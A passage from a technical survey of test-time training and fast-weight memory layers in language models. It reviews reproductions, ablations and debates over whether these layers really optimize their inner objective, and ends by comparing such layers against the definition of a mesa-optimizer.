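Most of the results for Titans and Atlas come from their developers. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to reproduce Titans at small scale. They had to test different interpretations because no official code was available and the original paper left several details open, such as whether the memory-as-context block can be stacked.

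The results were mixed. In predicting masked words in news articles, Titans was about as good as a standard model, with 5.51% accuracy against 5.58%. In recommending films, it was slightly worse than the standard model, though adding the memory to attention raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44. On a time-series task, the memory beat both baselines but did not reach the accuracy reported in the original paper. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term memory.

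Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles. Even after 50 passes, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory. The test resembles further training more than remembering within one text, but it suggests that such a memory depends on slow weights trained to work with it.

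LaCT's results were also mixed. *Universal Test-Time Training* compared the published LaCT design with a transformer that used only sliding-window attention. At 124 million parameters, LaCT scored 8.5% on retrieval, while the transformer scored 14.5%. At 760 million parameters, LaCT was ahead by about one point.

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. In *Titans*, a 340-million-parameter transformer has a WikiText perplexity of 31.52, worse than Gated DeltaNet's 27.01. Loo and colleagues trained models of the same size on a similar number of tokens and found the opposite order, with 25.34 for the transformer and 26.57 for Gated DeltaNet. The two papers used different training texts, which makes the absolute numbers hard to compare but does not obviously explain the reversal. A weak transformer baseline would make every recurrent layer in *Titans* look better against attention, though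 not necessarily against the other recurrent layers.

Both papers used a common training recipe for their models, but a learning rate that suits one layer may handicap another. Copying baseline figures from other papers is riskier still, because perplexity per token also depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. When von Oswald and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model, several recurrent layers had similar perplexities. With 145 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, perplexity was 17.37 for gated linear attention, 17.26 for DeltaNet and 17.02 for MesaNet. With 50 billion tokens, MesaNet's lead over DeltaNet shrank from 0.24 to 0.12. Differences of this size are smaller than the discrepancy between the two transformer comparisons, so crediting a new inner optimizer with an improvement requires carefully tuned baselines.

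## Updating weights on the next-token loss, 2025 to 2026

Most of the layers described so far train their memory on a local task, usually key-value binding (returning v when given k), and leave next-token prediction to the outer loop. But a model could also train on its next-token loss while it reads, because each new token shows how good its last prediction was. Researchers first did this in 2010, and by 2025 they could also train a large network to make good use of these updates.

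### Dynamic evaluation

Mikolov and others proposed the method, called dynamic evaluation, in 2010. A trained language model simply continues to take gradient steps on its next-token loss while someone tests it. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, improved on this. Their model first predicts a short segment, such as five words, with its current weights θ. Only then does it take a gradient step on that segment's loss L:

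θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + λ(θ₀ − θ).

The last term pulls the weights back towards their trained values θ₀, so older adjustments fade. Because the model predicts each word before training on it, its perplexity can be compared with that of a fixed model.

A refined version of this rule lowered the perplexity of a strong LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1 on *Wall Street Journal* articles and from 66.1 to 44.3 on a set of Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia articles were in their original order, and Krause and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from patterns shared between them.

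*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applies dynamic evaluation to Transformer-XL. On WikiText-103, it reduced the model's perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4 but cut its speed from 1,575 to 510 tokens per second.

Dynamic evaluation is also mismatched with ordinary training, which looks for weights that predict well without updates. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) describes dynamic evaluation as a proxy for a model with gradient-based fast weights. Training such a model would have required separate inner updates for each example in a batch, which was impractical.

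### Fast Weight Layers

*Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) made this computationally practical by updating only a small feedforward network on top of the transformer. Geoffrey Hinton, who had proposed two-speed weights in 1987, was a co-author.

A Fast Weight Layer processes the text twice. In the first pass, it predicts every token with its slow weights and computes a gradient for each prediction. In the second pass, the prediction at each position uses the slow weights minus a scaled sum of the gradients from earlier positions. Because all the gradients come from the same slow weights, the correction to a weight matrix is again linear attention, which the layer can compute in parallel. The outer loop lowers the second pass's loss by differentiating through the updates.

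With this layer, Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 16.6 at 1,340 tokens per second, nearly matching dynamic evaluation at more than twice the speed. In another experiment, the updates helped more when the outer training included them. A smaller transformer had a validation perplexity of 25.1. Switching on the updates only at test time lowered it to 24.1, and training the model with them lowered it to 22.4.

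Clark and colleagues did not expect the method to help much in a model the size of GPT-3. The benefit shrank in their first experiments with larger models.

### The end-to-end procedure

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, put the fast weights inside the network instead of on top. Yu Sun, who had developed the earlier test-time-training layers, led the project. The model is a transformer with sliding-window attention, and it processes a text as follows:

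1. It predicts the next 1K tokens with its current weights. Attention covers only the most recent 8K tokens, so anything older has to come from the weights.
2. It averages the next-token loss over those 1K tokens and computes the gradient for the feedforward layers in the last quarter of its blocks.
3. It takes one gradient step on these layers and continues with the next 1K tokens.

If W stands for the weights of these layers and ℓₜ for the loss at token t, the update for a batch of b tokens is

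W ← W − (η/b)[∇ℓ₁(W) + … + ∇ℓ_b(W)].

All other weights stay fixed, because updating the attention layers in the inner loop made outer training unstable. Each block with fast weights also gets a second feedforward layer that never changes during reading, to preserve what the model learned in training. As in LaCT, the attention window must be at least as long as a batch.

The outer loop optimizes the starting weights W₀. Dynamic evaluation starts from weights produced by ordinary training, which minimizes the average of ℓₜ(W₀). End-to-end training instead evaluates each ℓₜ at the weights the model will have at token t, after all the earlier updates. It then differentiates through those updates to compute the gradient for W₀.

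A model with two weights, u and v, shows why this matters. Suppose half of all texts contain only the letter a, the other half contain only b, and the model gives a the probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). Without updates, the lowest possible average loss is 0.693, which the model reaches by giving each letter a probability of 50%. Both u = v = 0 and u = 0, v = 2 achieve this, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. But at u = v = 0 both derivatives are zero, so the model can't learn from the text. With u = 0 and v = 2, one step of size 1 after reading an a moves u to 1, which raises the probability of another a to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.127. End-to-end training therefore favours the second starting point.

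Tandon and colleagues saw a similar difference in a small transformer without attention, which could remember earlier tokens only through its weight updates. The updates helped only slightly when the model started from ordinarily trained weights. After end-to-end training, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

### The inner objective takes the form of the base objective

The inner objective in end-to-end test-time training is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, which is also the base objective. The method has no learned projections to define a separate inner task. The inner loop applies this loss to one text, while the outer loop averages it over the training distribution.

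Even so, the two loops' objectives are not identical. An inner step lowers the loss on tokens the model has already processed. The outer loop uses each token's loss from before the model trains on that token, so an inner step lowers the outer loss only if it improves predictions of later tokens.

The inner data also change when the model generates text. After every 1K tokens, it takes a gradient step using the same formula as before, but the targets are its own output instead of human-written text. In a limited test with 8K tokens of generated text, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the continuations than to those of a full-attention model, and Tandon and colleagues judged about 20 samples reasonable.

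They also measured the effect of changing the objective. In models with 760 million parameters and 8K tokens of context, the loss was 2.827 without test-time training and 2.818 with LaCT-style key-value binding. A simplified version of that design scored 2.819, and replacing its local losses with the next-token loss lowered the loss to 2.806. This improvement of 0.013, or about 1.3% in perplexity, is small, but the comparison is better controlled than most because the size and placement of the fast weights stayed the same.

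### Loss, speed and recall at 128K tokens

The largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues trained them first on web text with 8K tokens of context, then on books at lengths up to 128K. The end-to-end model's loss was lower than full attention's by about the same margin at every length. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, which also had sliding-window attention, performed worse relative to full attention as the context grew. At 128K, the end-to-end model processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 GPU.

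Most of the advantage over full attention occurs early in the text, and some appears in the first 1K tokens, before the model has taken a gradient step, so the updates cannot account for all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because W₀ only has to suit the beginning of the text, whereas fixed weights must also suit every later part. The updates are still needed to keep up later in the text, since sliding-window attention alone had the worst loss of all the methods at 128K.

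Recall was poor. In texts of 128K tokens, the model found a hidden pass-key 6% of the time and a hidden number 5% of the time, compared with 99% and 86% for full attention. Sliding-window attention alone scored 7% and 5%. An 8K window covers about 6% of such a text, so the model probably found these facts only when they were still in the window. The weight updates evidently improved general prediction without storing details that seemed irrelevant when the model read them.

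Training is also slow, because the outer loop needs gradients of gradients, which the researchers' usual fast attention code does not support. Training was 3.4 times slower than with full attention at 8K tokens, where most training takes place, though it was 1.2 times as fast at 128K. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an existing transformer, but have not tested this.

### Reusing the weights of existing models

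Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, did start from existing models. A feedforward layer in a modern transformer first computes a hidden vector z and then multiplies it by a matrix W to get its output. In-Place TTT turns this last matrix into fast weights without adding a new memory. After each chunk of text, it adds a sum of outer products,

W ← W + η(v₁z₁ᵀ + … + v_c z_cᵀ),

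where each target v is a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including upcoming ones. The embeddings are the vectors with which the model represents tokens at its input. The targets use no tokens from beyond the chunk, and only later chunks read the changed weights.

The update is the additive write, a gradient step on the local loss −vᵀWz rather than on the model's next-token loss, though Feng and colleagues describe this objective as aligned with next-token prediction. Using upcoming tokens as targets can still help. If "Ada" precedes "Lovelace" early in a text, storing the embedding of "Lovelace" under the hidden vector for "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada", while storing the embedding of "Ada" itself would not. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that embeddings are almost orthogonal and that unrelated tokens contribute nothing on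 average.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT, and both versions were tested on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. In-Place TTT raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K, but lowered it by half a point at 4K. At 64K, it improved Qwen3-14B by 2.7 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B by 2.1 points.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, kept the same fast weights but changed the target. The target in their method, TTT-NTP, is the vector that enters the same feedforward layer at the next token, multiplied by a learned matrix. Unlike a plain embedding, this vector already reflects the context. They considered taking the gradient of the full next-token loss but rejected it because it would require too much computation and be too hard to parallelize.

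During training, TTT-NTP also uses additive writes. At test time, the model reads the whole prompt first and then fits the weights once by ridge regression, as the mesa-layer does. If the columns of Z are the hidden vectors and those of V are the targets, it finds the change D that minimizes

‖V − (W + D)Z‖² + λ‖D‖²,

and adds a scaled version of D to W before it writes its answer. For efficiency, it uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. The exact fit was essential. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with one large write that ignored how the hidden vectors overlap, LLaMA's average RULER score fell to 12.6%.

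The table shows average RULER scores for contexts from 4K to 32K tokens. All the methods except the released model had the same additional training.

| Model | As released | Additional training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

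TTT-NTP improved all four models by 2.9 to 4.1 points, while In-Place TTT left them worse than before. Additional training alone also hurt the three larger models, so this result doesn't show that In-Place TTT's updates do much harm. That training used two billion tokens or less, far fewer than in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

The two methods also differ in how they write at test time, so the table does not isolate the effect of the target. A separate experiment with Qwen3-4B isolates it by using the same update mechanism throughout. In that experiment, the single next vector beat three kinds of learned mixture by about five points or more at every length. On 215 questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP improved LLaMA by 5.6 points and Mistral by 3.7, or only about twelve and eight more correct answers, respectively.

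### Writing a context into memory tokens

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) puts a few trainable vectors, called memory tokens, in front of the input. To store a text at test time, the model takes up to five gradient steps on these vectors to lower its next-token loss on the text, while all its weights stay fixed. It then answers questions from the vectors, without access to the text.

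The inner loop minimizes the actual next-token loss, while the outer loop minimizes the loss on the answer. Lowering the inner loss makes the vectors supply what the model cannot predict from the preceding words. Taking several steps on the same text also lets the model correct earlier errors.

Kuratov and colleagues tested how well small models with eight memory vectors recalled random key-value pairs. With 64 pairs, a model that wrote its memory in an ordinary forward pass returned the correct value 19.3% of the time. One gradient step raised this to 58.6%, and five raised it to 99.1%. With 96 pairs, five steps still gave 88.4%. The models had to be trained through the gradient steps. Without this, accuracy was only 12.9% for eight pairs and one step. Some models became more accurate when they took more steps at test time than in training, and accuracy rose as the inner loss fell.

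Results on ordinary language were weaker. With a pretrained GPT-2 model, GradMem answered 54.9% of questions about single sentences correctly, compared with 42.6% for the forward-pass memory. The two performed almost equally in language modelling.

### Changing the outer loss instead

Next-token prediction may do little to train a model to retain a fact that matters only much later. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) therefore changes the outer-loop objective and leaves each layer's inner update unchanged.

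The model was trained on event logs from text-based games. A log might record that a key is in the pantry, and later that someone has moved it to the bedroom. After at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 other changes to the game world, the model must answer a question about where the key is. Training adds the loss on the answer to the ordinary next-token loss, so the outer loop can adjust how the memory stores, keeps and replaces such facts. The model answers each question using a temporary copy of its state, so neither the question nor its answer enters the memory it carries through the rest of the log.

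Compared with training on the logs alone, delayed questions raised LaCT's accuracy on BABILong from 25.6% to 31.1%. DeltaNet improved from 21.2% to 22.5%, which could be due to chance. RWKV-7, tested on a separate set of questions, improved from 22.6% to 27.2%. All three also improved by 1.5 to 7 points at finding single hidden facts.

Kim and Kothari point out that they trained each version only once, and that the questions also taught the models how to format an answer and when to stop. They did not establish that the delay itself helped, and their tests of different delays gave mixed results. DeltaNet also got worse at retrieving several values at once.

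### How long the updates last

| Design | What changes during use | How long the changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | all the model's weights | through the whole test set, fading gradually |
| Fast Weight Layers | a small network on top | one sequence; with Transformer-XL, they carry over between chunks and fade |
| End-to-end test-time training | feedforward layers in the last quarter of blocks | one document |
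| In-Place TTT | output matrices of selected feedforward layers | one document |
| TTT-NTP | the same kind of matrices | one prompt and its answer |
| GradMem | memory tokens | as long as someone keeps them |
| Delayed supervision | the existing layer's memory | one sequence |

GradMem can use the same memory to answer many questions about a text, but it starts again from the original vectors for each new text. In delayed supervision, only the additional training changes the slow weights.

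Resetting the weights between documents is a design choice. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applies dynamic evaluation to news and scientific papers and carries the weights over from each test document to the next, over a two-year test period. Feng and colleagues reset theirs to keep information from leaking between unrelated documents. Like Tandon and colleagues, they present their work as a step towards continual learning, but neither model retains anything from one document to the next.

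## Whether trained layers use their inner objective, 2026

If a trained layer helps because each step lowers its inner objective, extra steps should improve its predictions and reversed steps should make them worse. In 2026, researchers tested the effects of both extra and reversed steps.

### Extra steps, reversed steps and missing queries

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) examined two designs that use key-value binding: LaCT, which updates a small neural network once per large chunk of input, and ViTTT, a related layer for images. They doubted the usual description by designers that such layers memorize key-value pairs and retrieve them later.

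They first increased the number of gradient steps per update in trained models and changed nothing else. The extra steps usually lowered the inner loss, but the models got steadily worse at language modelling and at generating views of a scene from new positions.

The second experiment used new models trained with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so each update raised the inner loss. In a third, the layer read its memory with the key instead of the query. The table shows the results, with the image score in the middle column given in decibels (higher is better).

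| Version | Perplexity (LaCT, 760 million parameters) | New views (LaCT) | ImageNet accuracy (ViTTT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm. Liu and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-generating model and found that the two formed separate clusters. They concluded that these layers do not work by storage and retrieval.

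The experiments support this conclusion less strongly than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the harm from extra steps to a mismatch with training. The outer loop had adapted the keys, values and later layers to one inner step, and more steps produce outputs that the later layers were not trained on. The same would happen in a layer that does memorize, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. In LaCT, extra steps may also weaken older content, because the layer rescales its weights to their previous lengths after each update.

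ParaTTT also got worse when run for more rounds than in training, but Loo and colleagues reduced this effect by varying the number of rounds during training. Some GradMem models even benefited from extra steps. A fairer test of LaCT would train a separate model for each number of steps.

Reading with keys does not rule out retrieval either. Liu and colleagues expected reading with keys to fail because, in ordinary attention, each token would mostly match itself. But a LaCT language model reads from its memory for each chunk before writing that chunk to it, so a token's own value is not yet there. The token's key returns what the memory holds under similar earlier keys, which is still retrieval by similarity. Ba and colleagues' 2016 fast-weight network had no separate query projection and could recall stored digits.

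The separate clusters are also weak evidence. A query affects the output of a linear memory that starts at zero only through its dot products with the stored keys. Adding the same vector to every query would move the queries into a separate cluster, but would not change the memory's outputs if that vector were orthogonal to all the keys. This argument does not fully apply to a neural-network memory, but Liu and colleagues show no comparable plot for ordinary attention.

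Perplexity may also be too insensitive a measure. In LaCT language models, sliding-window attention handles most of the prediction. In the small model with a shared LaCT-style memory, blocking every write barely raised the loss, so a change in the direction of the updates could easily go unnoticed. The image results are more informative here because view-generating models depend more on their memory.

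### Rewriting the memory as linear attention

Liu and colleagues propose that the layers are really a form of linear attention. Their theorem covers any memory whose last layer is linear and has no bias:

f(k) = Wh(k),

where h(k) is the hidden vector that the earlier layers compute from the key. The loss depends on W only through the output f(k). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to W is the derivative of the loss with respect to f(k), times h(k)ᵀ. If u stands for −η times that derivative, a gradient step changes the last layer by

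W ← W + u h(k)ᵀ.

Each token therefore adds one outer product. After t tokens,

W = W₀ + u₁h₁(k₁)ᵀ + … + uₜhₜ(kₜ)ᵀ,

where hᵢ stands for the earlier layers as they were when token i arrived. Reading the memory with a query q gives

y = W₀h(q) + u₁[h₁(k₁)ᵀh(q)] + … + uₜ[hₜ(kₜ)ᵀh(q)],

with h in its latest state. This has the form of linear attention, with the hidden vectors as keys and queries and the u's as values, plus a contribution from the starting weights. Adding momentum to the updates only rescales the u's.

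The algebra holds for every loss that depends on the memory's output, which is also why it reveals so little about what the memory does. For LaCT's loss, −f(k)ᵀv, the effective value is

u = ηv.

For half the squared error, ½‖f(k) − v‖², it is

u = η(v − f(k)).

With a squared error, the "value" in the rewritten formula is therefore the prediction error. Yang and colleagues used this rewriting in 2024 to train DeltaNet in parallel, but did not suggest that DeltaNet fails to correct errors. A theorem in *Vision-TTT* (2026) likewise describes online gradient descent on a linear memory as linear attention with the memory's current output subtracted from the value.

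In the earlier example with overlapping keys a and b, the effective value at b was −0.6 because of what the layer had already stored at a. With an empty memory, it would have been 0. Ordinary linear attention would use 0 in both cases, because it computes a token's value from that token's vector alone.

When the earlier layers of the memory also learn during reading, the effective keys and queries depend on previous tokens too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence prevents parallel computation over the text, the main practical advantage of linear attention. Their theorem gives very different layers the same name, so it cannot by itself show whether a layer corrects its errors. The rewriting is more informative for LaCT because the effective value in LaCT contains no error.

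### From 16.43 to 16.80

Liu and colleagues then turned LaCT into plain linear attention by removing one component at a time. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The last column gives the speed of the memory layer alone, in millions of tokens per second, using the faster implementation where there are two.

| Version | Perplexity | New views | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | 16.43 | 25.94 | 4.3 |
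| 1. Update only the memory's last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 10.6 |
| 2. No rescaling of weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | 30.2 |
| 3. One linear layer instead of a network | 16.23 | 25.71 | 49.7 |
| 4. No learned step size for each token | 16.12 | 25.70 | 54.0 |
| 5. No momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 57.3 |
| 6. No Muon, leaving linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 124.6 |

The paper gives two figures for the total increase in perplexity from this reduction. The introduction gives the full model an advantage of 0.87 points, but that is the gap between the last variant (16.80) and the best one (15.93), which is not the full model because it freezes most of the memory. The results section gives about 0.4, the gap between the last variant and the unmodified LaCT (16.43).

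How small these increases are depends on the comparison. An increase of 0.87 is about 5%, and one of 0.37 is about 2%. In the MesaNet experiments with one billion parameters, DeltaNet and MesaNet differed by less than 2%, so researchers in this field report gains of that size as improvements.

The first row below the baseline is the most damaging for LaCT's design. Letting the whole network learn during reading gave a worse result than training only its last layer, and ran at less than half the speed. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that neural-network memories are hard to fit in a single pass. If LaCT updates only the last layer and stops rescaling the weights, the updates no longer depend on earlier ones, so it can compute them in parallel. With these two changes, Liu and colleagues trained the language model 1.19 times as fast without losing quality.

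Nearly all the damage in language modelling came from removing Muon, the optimizer that gives every direction of an update about the same strength. Muon is also the component for which the rewriting as linear attention is least convincing. In the derivation for LaCT, Liu and colleagues apply Muon to each token's outer product separately and add up the results, whereas the layer applies it to a gradient that already combines many tokens. Muon is not linear, so the results generally differ. For example, two identical outer products count twice if Muon processes them separately but only once if it processes their sum. Muon therefore seems to help LaCT in a way that the linear attention description does not capture, though not necessarily by lowering the inner loss.

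Liu and colleagues experimented only on LaCT and ViTTT. They expect the results to extend to Titans and Atlas, which also meet the theorem's conditions, but did not test them.

### Why ascent can match descent

In the October preprint *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) examined the gradient-ascent result more closely. LaCT and ViTTT both use the loss −f(k)ᵀv, and Hu proves that ascent and descent on this loss are equivalent after a change of signs.

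The proof compares two networks with the same keys, values, queries and step sizes. The last layer of the memory starts at W₀ in the first network, which uses gradient ascent, and at −W₀ in the second, which uses gradient descent. The memory's earlier layers start with the same weights in both networks. The gradient for the last layer is −v h(k)ᵀ, which does not depend on W. Ascent subtracts ηv h(k)ᵀ from the last layer and descent adds it, so the two last layers remain negatives of each other.

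In the earlier layers, the gradient is proportional to W, so it has opposite signs in the two networks. Since the networks also step in opposite directions, both make the same change, and their earlier layers remain identical. The outputs of the two memories differ only in sign. If the matrix that processes the output also has the opposite sign in the second network, the networks compute the same function.

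Suppose all quantities are single numbers, with k = 2, v = 6, W = 0 and a step size of 0.1. Descent moves W to 1.2, and ascent moves it to −1.2. Reading at k then gives 2.4 after descent or −2.4 after ascent, and a later weight of −1 turns the second result into the first.

Training can find such weights, since it only evaluates the network's predictions. Liu and colleagues also explain their result by saying that the learned projections absorb the sign, but they still count the result as evidence against memorization. Hu's proof undermines this inference, because if the ascent network can be the descent network with some signs reversed, its success is compatible with any account of what the descent network does, including storage and retrieval.

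The equivalence holds only if any further operation on the gradients flips the sign of its output when the sign of its input flips, as ordinary momentum and rescaling by length do. A fixed term added to the memory's output can also break the symmetry. In ViTTT, one part of the memory is a convolution, and Hu found that the code for the ascent experiment left that part's updates unchanged, so the signs would have to change only in the other part. Hu also stresses that two separately trained networks need not reach matching solutions.

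The symmetry also suggests some caution about the ablation. If LaCT meets the conditions and its initial weights favour neither sign, the ascent and descent models differ only in their random starting points, and their perplexity gap of 0.24 would be ordinary variation between training runs. Several steps in the ablation changed perplexity by less than 0.24, and Liu and colleagues report a single value for each.

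### Removing the prediction from trained models

A squared error has no such symmetry, so layers that use it allow a better test. Hu chose TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, whose trained weights are public. Their inner loss differs slightly from the plain squared error because they normalize the memory's output before comparing it with the target. This normalization changes which parts of the error affect the gradient.

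Normalization discards the length of the output, so changing that length cannot lower the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the normalized output. At the start of training, when the learned scales of the normalization are all equal, this removes almost all of the prediction from the error and leaves only a term that contains the target. The prediction term reappears once training makes the scales unequal. In three trained models, Hu found that its size averaged between 25% and 32% of that of the whole gradient.

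Hu then changed the inner update of two trained TTT-Linear models, without retraining them, while they processed Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Hu split the text into 49 windows of 2,048 tokens and reset the memory at the start of each.

| Inner update | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
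| Prediction removed, same step length | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed sign | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Removing the prediction raised perplexity by about 3%. The loss hardly changed when Hu rescaled each remaining gradient to its original length, so weaker writes do not explain the increase. The removal did little or no harm near the start of a window and generally more towards the end. This pattern is consistent with uncorrected errors accumulating, but the experiment does not establish that cause.

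Freezing the memory raised perplexity by a factor of 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. These networks clearly depend on their updates, unlike LaCT-style models, where window attention can take over. But this does not show that the updates help because they lower the inner loss. A network trained to use an additive memory would presumably also perform much worse without it.

Reversing the sign without retraining made both models collapse. This does not contradict the result from Liu and colleagues, because the two experiments test different things. A trained network depends on the sign of its memory's contents and cannot adapt to a reversal without retraining. The same would be true of a network with LaCT's loss, so the collapse is no better evidence for error correction than successful retraining is against it.

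The 3% increase is the most relevant figure, but it probably understates how much the update depends on error. The term that remains after the removal still depends on the current output, because the gradient has no component along that output. Suppose the scales are equal, the normalized output is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the target is (2, −2, 2, −2). The target points in the same direction as the output, so the remaining term is zero and the layer writes nothing. If the target is instead (1, 1, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to the output, the layer makes a full write. Because the altered update still differs between correct and wrong directions, Hu does not treat the altered layer as a purely additive memory.

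The evidence also has narrower limits. All the perplexities come from one book, which may have been in the models' training data. Hu gives no error bars for the differences because adjacent tokens are not independent. Removing the prediction also removed a learned offset, whose separate effect is unknown. Hu did not run the perplexity test on TTT-MLP.

### Ascent on a squared error

Retraining with ascent is a more meaningful test when the loss is a squared error. Hu ran this test on a small classifier with a plain linear memory. In each episode, the network stored 12 labelled examples from eight classes in its memory, then classified another example. After 600 steps of outer training, the descent version was right 79.5% of the time and the ascent version 70.4%, averaged over three runs each. Runs within each group differed by about one percentage point.

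This supports the idea that lowering the inner loss is useful, but the ascent version also scored above the 12.5% that guessing would give, so a memory that moves away from its inner objective can still be quite useful. The update rule shows how. If a memory starts at zero and stores the value v three times under the same key of length one, descent with Hu's step size of 0.35 brings its output to 0.73v. Ascent multiplies the error by 1.35 each time and brings the output to −1.46v. The inner loss is then about six times its starting value, but the output still lies along v, and a later layer can reverse its sign.

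A layer can therefore be useful largely because of the content its gradient steps write, and only partly because those steps reduce the loss. In this experiment, reducing the loss added about nine percentage points. Hu used the same settings for both versions rather than tuning each separately, so tuning might change the gap. The result is also not direct evidence about large language models, whose outer loops have far more weights with which to compensate.

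### Recall and replacement

Models with similar average perplexity can differ greatly in what their memories retain. In ParaTTT, Loo and colleagues replaced the delta-rule update in the memory's hidden layer with an additive one. WikiText perplexity barely changed, from 25.46 to 25.62, but accuracy in extracting facts from web pages fell from 41.9% to 28.4%, and accuracy in finding a hidden fact at 4,000 tokens fell from 32.6% to 7.2%. The two versions approximate the same sequence of gradient steps in different ways, and both keep the delta rule in the last layer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the inner objective. It does show that the modified LaCT models might have lost recall even though their perplexity was almost unchanged.

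LaCT can store and retrieve key-value pairs when the task requires it. Kuratov and colleagues trained small LaCT models to recall random pairs, as a comparison for GradMem. They describe LaCT as a strong baseline, though its accuracy varied considerably between runs, especially with many pairs, and it had about 48 times as much memory as GradMem.

There is direct evidence that the trained memory in delta-rule layers lowers its inner loss over a whole text. Li and colleagues measured how well three trained models reproduced all the values in a sequence of 32,000 tokens, first with their initial memory and then with their final one. The squared error fell by 71% in DeltaNet, by 76% in DeltaNet with a learned starting memory and by 82% in DeltaTTT, which stacks two delta-rule memories. The models ranked in the same order on accuracy in finding hidden facts, with DeltaTTT the most accurate.

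Three models and one sequence cannot show that the better fit caused the better recall. The size of the reduction is also surprising. A matrix with 64-dimensional keys can store at most 64 arbitrary associations, so the values in these models must be far from arbitrary. Each token's key and value come from the same vector, and the outer loop can make the value easy to predict from the key. A low inner loss may therefore reflect general regularities in the text more than memory for particular facts.

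Li and colleagues also trained a version of DeltaTTT whose second memory keeps its learned starting weights during reading. It found 36.0% of the hidden facts, compared with 50.5% for the complete layer. Unlike Hu's frozen models, this version could adapt to the missing updates during training, so the drop is better evidence that the updates matter.

Error correction should matter most when a new value replaces an old one. Hu calculated how quickly this happens in a plain linear memory that stores an old value r times under one key of length one, then a new value r times under the same key. With an additive rule, both values end up equally strong. With the delta rule, the strength of the old value relative to the new one is

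(1 − η)ʳ.

With η = 0.04, the old value is still half as strong as the new one after each has been written 17 times. Hu measured typical step sizes, adjusted for key length, of about 0.001 to 0.04 across the layers of the TTT-Linear models. At the lower end of that range, weakening the old value by the same amount would take roughly 500 writes or more.

Hu warns against reading these numbers as the speed at which a trained model revises a fact, because TTT-Linear normalizes its outputs and computes its gradients in mini-batches. Removing the prediction could have made so little difference on *War and Peace* because the steps were small, or because the text lacked passages in which anything needed replacing. Telling these explanations apart requires texts in which a stated fact later changes, and Hu proposes testing on such texts next.

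## Whether a built-in optimizer is a mesa-optimizer

A network with delta-rule layers is a mesa-optimizer on a loose reading of the 2019 definition, but not on a strict one. It fits the loose reading because its delta-rule layers take a gradient step at every token, which is optimization of some kind. But Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" to mean a criterion for selecting outputs. A delta-rule layer selects the entries of a matrix, and what it reads from that matrix is only one of many influences on the network's output.

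### The definition, criterion by criterion

The table applies the strict reading to four kinds of sequence layer and to TreeQN, the game-playing network with a built-in look-ahead tree.

| Design | What the inner process varies | Objective | Chosen by designers | Chosen by training | How far the result reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield attention | the query, a single vector | energy of the query, given the stored patterns | the energy and the update | the projections that produce patterns and queries | one output of one layer |
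| Delta rule | a memory matrix | squared error on the current key-value pair | the loss and the single step | keys, values, queries, step sizes | later reads of that matrix in the same text |
| Mesa-layer | a memory matrix | squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty | the form of the loss and the solver | keys, values, queries, strength of the penalty | one output; the layer solves the problem again at the next token |
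| End-to-end test-time training | feedforward weights in the last quarter of the blocks | next-token loss on the text so far | the loss and the gradient step | the starting weights and all fixed weights | every later prediction in the document |
| TreeQN | sequences of actions, to a set depth | predicted rewards and values | the tree and the rule for comparing branches | the models that predict states, rewards and values | the agent's next action, and so the course of the game |

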